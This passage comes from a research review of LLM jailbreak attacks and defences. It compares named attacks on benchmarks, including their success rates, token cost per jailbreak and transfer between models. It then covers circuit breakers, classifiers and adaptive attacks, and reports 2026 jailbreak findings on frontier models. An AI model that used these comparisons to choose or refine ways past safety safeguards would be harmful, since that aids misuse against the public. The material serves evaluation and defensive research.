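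Changing the requests can alter the ranking of attacks. Xu and colleagues repeated their tests with new requests that had little overlap with HarmBench. Persuasion's success rate rose from 10% to 48% on OpenAI's o1-mini, while the rate for ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside another task, fell from 79.5% to 36% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Public benchmark requests may also end up in training data. To test the effect, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. Attack success fell by an average of 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 on the new requests. Newer models were still more resistant than the fine-tuned ones, so exposure to the benchmark probably doesn't explain all of their improvement.

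Researchers may not be able to reproduce an attack's published success rate even when they try to keep everything the same. Maple and colleagues failed to do so for some attacks. They point to newer target models and to three definitions of success in the literature: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or it fulfils the harmful request. Many attacks also have adjustable settings, and a paper may report results for only one configuration.

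### Security Cube: thirteen attacks on several measures

Xu and colleagues built Security Cube, a framework that measures the cost, consistency and transfer of attacks as well as their success. They used it to test 13 attacks with 200 HarmBench requests on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o and Llama Guard judged the answers, and people settled their disagreements.

| Attack | Level | Average success | Tokens per request | Variation between attempts | Success after transfer |
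|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: text in reversed order | Token | 42% | 2,406 | 0.11 | 23% |
| Best-of-N: scrambled text | Token | 18% | 28,781 | 0.16 | 4% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' template with a searched suffix | Both | 58% | 444,005 | 0.03 | 43% |
| ReNeLLM: request hidden in another task | Prompt | 67% | 5,682 | 0.44 | 32% |
| ActorBreaker: multi-turn conversation | Prompt | 61% | 81,789 | 0.15 | 31% |
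| CodeAttacker: request as code | Prompt | 55% | 889 | 0.06 | 18% |
| GPTFuzzer: varied templates | Prompt | 52% | 15,959 | 0.24 | 8% |
| PAIR | Prompt | 50% | 74,162 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Zeng and colleagues' persuasion | Prompt | 49% | 13,790 | 0.20 | 36% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Prompt | 40% | 57,205 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Multijail: translation | Prompt | 30% | 1,827 | 0.18 | 19% |
| CipherChat | Prompt | 27% | 3,890 | 0.27 | 4% |
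| DrAttack: request in separate parts | Prompt | 26% | 13,734 | 0.12 | 11% |

The token counts are for Llama 3 8B. To test transfer, Xu and colleagues built the prompts on four models and sent them to three others.

ReNeLLM has the highest average success but is also the least consistent. Xu and colleagues measured consistency by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions. The scores behave like the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate of $p$. An attack that works five times out of ten scores 0.5, and one that always works or never works scores 0. DrAttack's score may therefore be low largely because it consistently fails. ReNeLLM's high score means that its result often changes from one prompt to the next, which is a smaller problem for an attacker who can retry.

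The average for Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack is misleading in a different way. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, so none of the ten had a success rate anywhere near 58%. Xu and colleagues capture this with a concentration index, where $\alpha_i$ is the success rate on model $i$:

$$\text{CIPA} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

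The index is 0.10 for an attack that works equally well on all ten models, and about 0.17 for one that works equally well on six and never on the other four. The measured value was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker.

Attacks differ even more in how many tokens they use. On Llama 3 8B, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack succeeded 97% of the time and CodeAttacker 57.5%. Dividing tokens per request by the success rate gives about 458,000 tokens per jailbreak for the first attack and 1,500 for CodeAttacker. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular question may choose the attack with the higher success rate, but someone who wants many harmful answers would do better with CodeAttacker.

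The ratio of success on the new model to success on the original one can be misleading too. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, although its transferred prompts worked only 11% of the time. An attack that does badly on a well-protected original model can easily get a high ratio on a weaker one.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of successful attacks that each of five defences stopped: two that screen prompts, one that adds a safety reminder, one that rewrites answers and one that retrains the model. Llama Guard, used to screen prompts, stopped at least 94% of successful Flip and Best-of-N attacks on the two models tested. It stopped about a third of persuasion attacks and at most a quarter of PAIR's. But it also stopped at least 93% of attacks by CodeAttacker and GPTFuzzer, so readability alone doesn't get an attack past a filter.

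### The MLCommons benchmark

For the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, Maple and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks add to the unsafe answers a model already gives. They sent 264 requests in 11 categories of harm to eight open-weight models, both plainly and with jailbreaks applied. They then calculated a resilience gap, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack.

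The test covers only single-turn, black-box, prompt-level attacks in text. It leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, agents that use tools, and attacks that need the model's weights. This version also leaves out closed models. Maple and colleagues used 12 published attacks but excluded one from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it. They don't name the attacks, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training against the test.

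The rate of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The average increase was about 21 points for the three models that Maple and colleagues class as smaller, which have at most 31 billion parameters. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have detected the jailbreaks or been unable to interpret the altered prompts.

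Unsafe answers had the most room to increase on requests that models usually refuse. They rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. These baselines rest on few unsafe answers. For example, 1.56% is three out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models. Maple and colleagues also selected the requests instead of sampling them at random. They chose ones that at least two of 12 screening models had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most of the others had handled safely.

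The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it can therefore count as unsafe, though it would fail Huang and colleagues' test of a complete answer. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on acceptability and 0.63 on practical help.

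On answers with human labels, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of answers, and this one flagged only 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

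### Coherent and incoherent attacks side by side

In Security Cube, the ten prompt-level attacks had an average success rate of 46%, compared with 30% for the two token-level ones. These levels only partly match the division between coherent and incoherent jailbreaks, so the averages aren't a fair comparison of the two kinds. Xu and colleagues didn't test GCG, and the only attack they tested that searches for a suffix also uses a readable template.

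That mixed attack did very well on older models and on the open ones, but failed on four closed models: o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. ActorBreaker, whose prompts are readable, succeeded on 25% to 73% of requests to these four. Xu and colleagues attribute the mixed attack's failures to newer safety training. Access may be just as important, because the suffix search works best when it can use the target's output probabilities. The mixed attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on two fairly recent open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. On the new requests, its success rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%, a jump so large that the original zero may reflect something about the test setup.

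The MLCommons results can be compared with each other because they come from one judge and one set of models. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small alterations of the text scored between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. Changing the framing of a request therefore seems to work better than disguising its text, though some models may have failed to decode the disguised requests. The attacks are also unnamed, so we can't tell whether any used a GCG-style suffix.

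Direct comparisons of GCG and PAIR give conflicting results. PAIR beat GCG on Vicuna in Chao and colleagues' tests, but an adapted GCG beat PAIR when Boreiko and colleagues made every attack pass the same perplexity filter. The two experiments used different requests, models and versions of GCG, so they don't establish whether coherent or incoherent attacks are stronger in general.

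## Defences trained or built against both kinds, 2024 to 2026

The defences of 2023, such as perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, worked mainly against adversarial suffixes, and a fluent story often got past them. From 2024, developers also tried to prevent harmful answers regardless of the prompt's form, by changing the model's training or by putting classifiers around it.

### Training against an attacker

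The developers of HarmBench also introduced R2D2, which trains a model against GCG while GCG is attacking it. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests with suffixes. At each training step, it improves some of these suffixes with a few steps of GCG, using the model's current weights. It then updates the weights to make the target opening $y^\star$ less likely and a refusal $r$ more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, s)$$

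The first term is about 0.92 when a suffix $s$ gives the target opening a probability of 0.6, and about 0.05 once training has cut that probability to 0.05. A further loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. Reusing old suffixes takes much less compute than running GCG from scratch, but the training still takes much more than ordinary fine-tuning.

R2D2 trains a model on gibberish suffixes, which ordinary safety data lacks, but its protection does not extend far beyond them. Andriushchenko and colleagues broke the R2D2 model far more often with a readable prompt than with their usual suffix attack. In HarmBench's tests, the model was also much weaker against PAIR and TAP than against GCG. The likely reason is that every attack in the training data was a plain request followed by a GCG suffix, so the loss did not cover requests framed in other ways.

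Latent adversarial training replaces the suffix with a change to the model's activations. An inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes refusal least likely, and the outer training step adjusts the weights to refuse anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, \, a + \delta)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Activations are continuous, so gradient steps work on them as they did on pixels in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. The inner search therefore needs a handful of passes through the network instead of thousands. The defence also isn't limited to gibberish prompts, because every prompt affects the answer through activations.

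A long role-play may move the activations further than the limit $\epsilon$ allowed in training, but raising $\epsilon$ too far can make the model refuse harmless requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also found that the training concentrates refusal in fewer directions, and that the trained models were more vulnerable when researchers computed a refusal direction from the model itself and removed it.

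### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and others introduced in 2024, disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. The training data consists of harmful answers and harmless conversations. If $a_0$ is the original model's activation and $a_\theta$ the new model's, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(a_\theta, a_0)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert a_\theta - a_0 \rVert$$

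Suppose the original activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4). At the start of training the new activation is the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns the activation to (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. The later layers no longer receive the representation from which they produced the answer, and the model typically produces nonsense. The second loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

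This training should in principle work equally well against gibberish and stories, because it targets the harmful answer that both lead to. Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers against their 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report the share of successful attacks that the defence stopped, which together with the original success rates gives these figures:

| Attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
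|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a searched suffix | 91.0% | 9.2% | 97.0% | 10.0% |
| Best-of-N: scrambled text | 23.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Flip: reversed text | 26.0% | 7.6% | 19.5% | 4.5% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 42.5% | 37.0% | 8.7% |
| Persuasion | 60.0% | 19.5% | 39.0% | 1.5% |
| ReNeLLM: request hidden in another task | 91.0% | 28.5% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| CodeAttacker: request as code | 73.0% | 14.5% | 57.5% | 41.0% |
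| ActorBreaker: multi-turn conversation | 76.0% | 28.2% | 68.0% | 51.5% |

The defence stopped at least 70% of the attacks in the first three rows, which use a suffix or altered text. Its effect on readable attacks varied much more. On Llama 3, persuasion attacks almost never worked, but multi-turn conversations still worked about half the time. This may be because harmful content in a long conversation arrives in pieces, surrounded by harmless text, so it looks less like the harmful answers used in training. The test did not include a purely unreadable suffix.

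Circuit breakers are very cheap to run. Xu and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary mathematics and logic tasks, and measured these extra costs for the five defences:

| Defence | How it works | Tokens | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety reminder to the system prompt | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |
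| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts using a model's internal state | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Llama Guard | Screens prompts with a separate model | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | Rewrites answers | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

Hidden State Guard stopped the most attacks. For 11 of the 13 methods, it stopped at least 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which fits the finding that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. It stopped less than half of the translated requests and ActorBreaker attacks. The safety reminder stopped 94% of otherwise successful persuasion attacks on Llama 3 but only about 1% on Mistral, presumably because a reminder can only reinforce refusals that the model has already learned.

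### Changing the reference in RLHF

Su and colleagues' modified objective, E-RLHF, acts earlier, during preference training itself, by making the reference model more cautious on harmful prompts. The DPO version keeps the form of the loss from the first section but changes the prompt that the reference model receives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \tilde\rho(y_w) - \beta \log \tilde\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \tilde\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_s)$$

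where $x_s$ is the harmful prompt with the cautionary sentence added. If that sentence cuts the reference model's odds of complying from 0.25 to 0.05, the final odds at the optimum are also five times lower, whatever the reward gap.

The results for individual attacks show how the modest average improvement on HarmBench was distributed:

| Attack | Supervised fine-tuning only | Ordinary DPO | Modified DPO |
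|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 59.3% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| GBDA | 35.5% | 39.0% | 31.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.8% | 46.8% | 36.3% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| TAP | 65.0% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 56.8% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Persuasion | 26.8% | 28.8% | 27.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 35.5% | 37.2% | 31.1% |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the modified version lowered the average for the three token searches by about 8 percentage points and the average for the five readable attacks by about 5, a small improvement against both kinds that doesn't solve either.

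The first two columns also help show whether preference optimisation resists suffixes better than supervised fine-tuning, because they compare two versions of the same model, unlike most of the evidence from Meade and colleagues. On HarmBench, ordinary DPO did not change the average success rate of the three token searches. But on 100 AdvBench requests, it cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 47%, and the modified version cut it to 38%. The benefit evidently depends a good deal on the requests.

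The method requires no extra computation during training. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the modified model scored 6.6, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 for the model both started from. Adding the cautionary sentence for harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method depends on identifying the harmful ones, which Su and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

### Reasoning over a written policy

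OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its reasoning models. In the first of two training stages, a model receives OpenAI's safety policy along with a request, reasons about which rules apply and answers. A judge model keeps the good examples. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly.

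Ordinary RLHF comparisons record which answer people preferred, but not why. Deliberative alignment also trains the model's reasoning, and the model considers the request and decides how to respond before it writes the first word of its answer. An attack that only makes the answer more likely to start with "Sure" should therefore have less effect.

Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment among the safety methods used for OpenAI's o1-mini. The 13 attacks succeeded on o1-mini 16.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

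| Attack on o1-mini | Success |
|---|---|
| Template with a searched suffix | 0% |
| Flip: reversed text | 0% |
| Best-of-N: scrambled text | 3.5% |
| Persuasion | 10.0% |
| PAIR | 16.5% |
| CodeAttacker: request as code | 33.0% |
| ActorBreaker: multi-turn conversation | 53.0% |
| ReNeLLM: request hidden in another task | 68.5% |

Altered text and the suffix attack almost never worked, while some readable attacks worked more than half the time. A policy helps only if the model recognises that a rule applies, which is harder when the request is spread over several turns or hidden inside another task.

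These results can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. OpenAI also filtered o1-mini's pretraining data and added external safeguards, and limited access to the model may have weakened the suffix search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Xu and colleagues list only guardrails and RLHF, had an average of 23.2%, not much worse than o1-mini's.

Most of the extra computation at run time comes from the reasoning. A model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token refusal generates four times as many tokens as one that refuses straight away. OpenAI reported fewer wrong refusals than with GPT-4o, which is plausible because a written policy also describes which requests the model should answer.

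### Classifiers for inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, leave the chat model unchanged and add two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. To produce training data for the classifiers, a language model writes large numbers of harmful and harmless examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Developers then translate the examples into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.

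The output classifier is important for defending against coherent attacks. A story may disguise a request for a forbidden recipe, but the answer has to contain the recipe to be useful. The attacker must therefore get the model to write a harmful answer that the classifier doesn't recognise as harmful, whether the prompt was a story or a string of symbols.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. These rates cover a mixture of attack styles and don't separate readable attacks from unreadable ones. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, whereas Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter would flag about 8.9%. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, a few participants got past all eight levels.

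### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of the figures so far come from testing defences against attacks that already existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

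Only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO, mainly concern jailbreaks. RPO optimises a piece of safety text to add to the prompt. Most of the others address prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text), so the results cover prompt injection much better than jailbreaks.

| Defence | Approach | Success in static tests | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
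| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify the text | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | – | 71% |
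| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Near zero | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues generally kept each defence's original test, so the success rates aren't comparable between defences. They checked every successful attack by hand to rule out errors by an automated judge.

Each attack follows the same loop. It proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best and uses them to improve the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues filled in this loop in four ways:

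- Gradient search estimates which tokens to change, as GCG does.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model suggests prompts, and training updates its weights to favour suggestions that score well.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and has a language model alter the better ones.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

They found gradient attacks still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. All the successful prompts they print are readable. RPO is a partial exception, since gradient search broke it 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The gradient optimisers in *Claudini* later broke a MetaSecAlign model too, so a defence broken by adapted readable attacks may also be vulnerable to suffixes.

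In Xu and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers held the success rate of persuasion attacks to 1.5% on Llama 3. However, a reinforcement learning attack against the same type of defence reached 100% on HarmBench requests. The low rate for persuasion therefore did not show that circuit breakers would withstand other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Searching for new attacks during training gave real robustness, but only to the kinds of attack included in the search. R2D2 and latent adversarial training also search for attacks during training. R2D2 searched only for suffixes, and its results show how much robustness depends on which kinds of attack the search includes. Nobody has found an efficient way to search over all the readable ways to make a request.

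On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers succeeded every time. The humans were counted as successful if any one of them broke the defence. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search, but a company that releases a model to the public does face the combined efforts of many attackers.

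### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption does if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day, but they accept that classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

AI companies now defend their safeguards largely on the grounds that breaking them takes substantial resources. In a June 2026 statement about its Claude Fable 5 model, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present. It aims to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very resource-intensive to find, and use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. To support this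 monitoring, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has real drawbacks with customers.

OpenAI makes a related argument in the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a safeguard that fails at one step can still prevent the harm at another. For example, if an attacker needs four dangerous answers and monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the attacker gets all four unnoticed about 6% of the time. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI describes its aim as making malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work.

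The independence assumption is the weak part of this argument. A universal jailbreak may defeat the same safeguard at every step, and once someone publishes it, other attackers can use it with almost no effort. The effort needed to find the jailbreak then protects the company only if the company detects and fixes it quickly. External classifiers and monitoring also don't protect open models that people run on their own computers, because anyone can run the model without them.

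The effort an attack takes still matters in practice, because an attacker who needs weeks of expert work is more likely to give up or be noticed than one who needs a few minutes and a prompt from Reddit.

### Frontier systems in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort a jailbreak takes by having experts try to jailbreak new models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes longer and more sophisticated attacks for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Because the improvement is limited to certain kinds of request, it seems to come partly from safeguards aimed at particular dangers and not from a general improvement in refusal.

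AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release and used the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card. The testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning more information about the system than an ordinary user has but less than full access to its weights, so their times don't show how long an outsider would need. The times also can't be compared directly with the six hours for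 GPT-5.5, since the conditions may have differed.

These findings seem to conflict with those of FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model. But FAR.AI tried combinations of published techniques, whereas AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between static and adaptive tests. These results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists well-known jailbreaks very well but skilled, well-informed attackers much less well. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in August 2026 kept the July version's safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

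Some of this protection lies outside the model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biology experts describe conversations in which the model, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its commercial interface, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. On another task in the report, the version with safeguards refused outright. A success rate for the finished service therefore does not measure the effect of RLHF or any other training alone.

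Strong safeguards also block legitimate work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted professionals, completed 95%. The same request could come from a defender or an attacker, so the difference doesn't measure the rate of false refusals. OpenAI's solution is to check who is asking, which can't be done by training on the text of prompts.

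On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understands that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon.

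Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The government's evidence isn't public. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, the government later lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July after limiting a preview to trusted partners at the government's request.

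The potential harm from a successful jailbreak has also grown. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended computer network. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. A universal jailbreak of the Astra models could therefore give an attacker far more capability than one of GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, so the test did not measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass.
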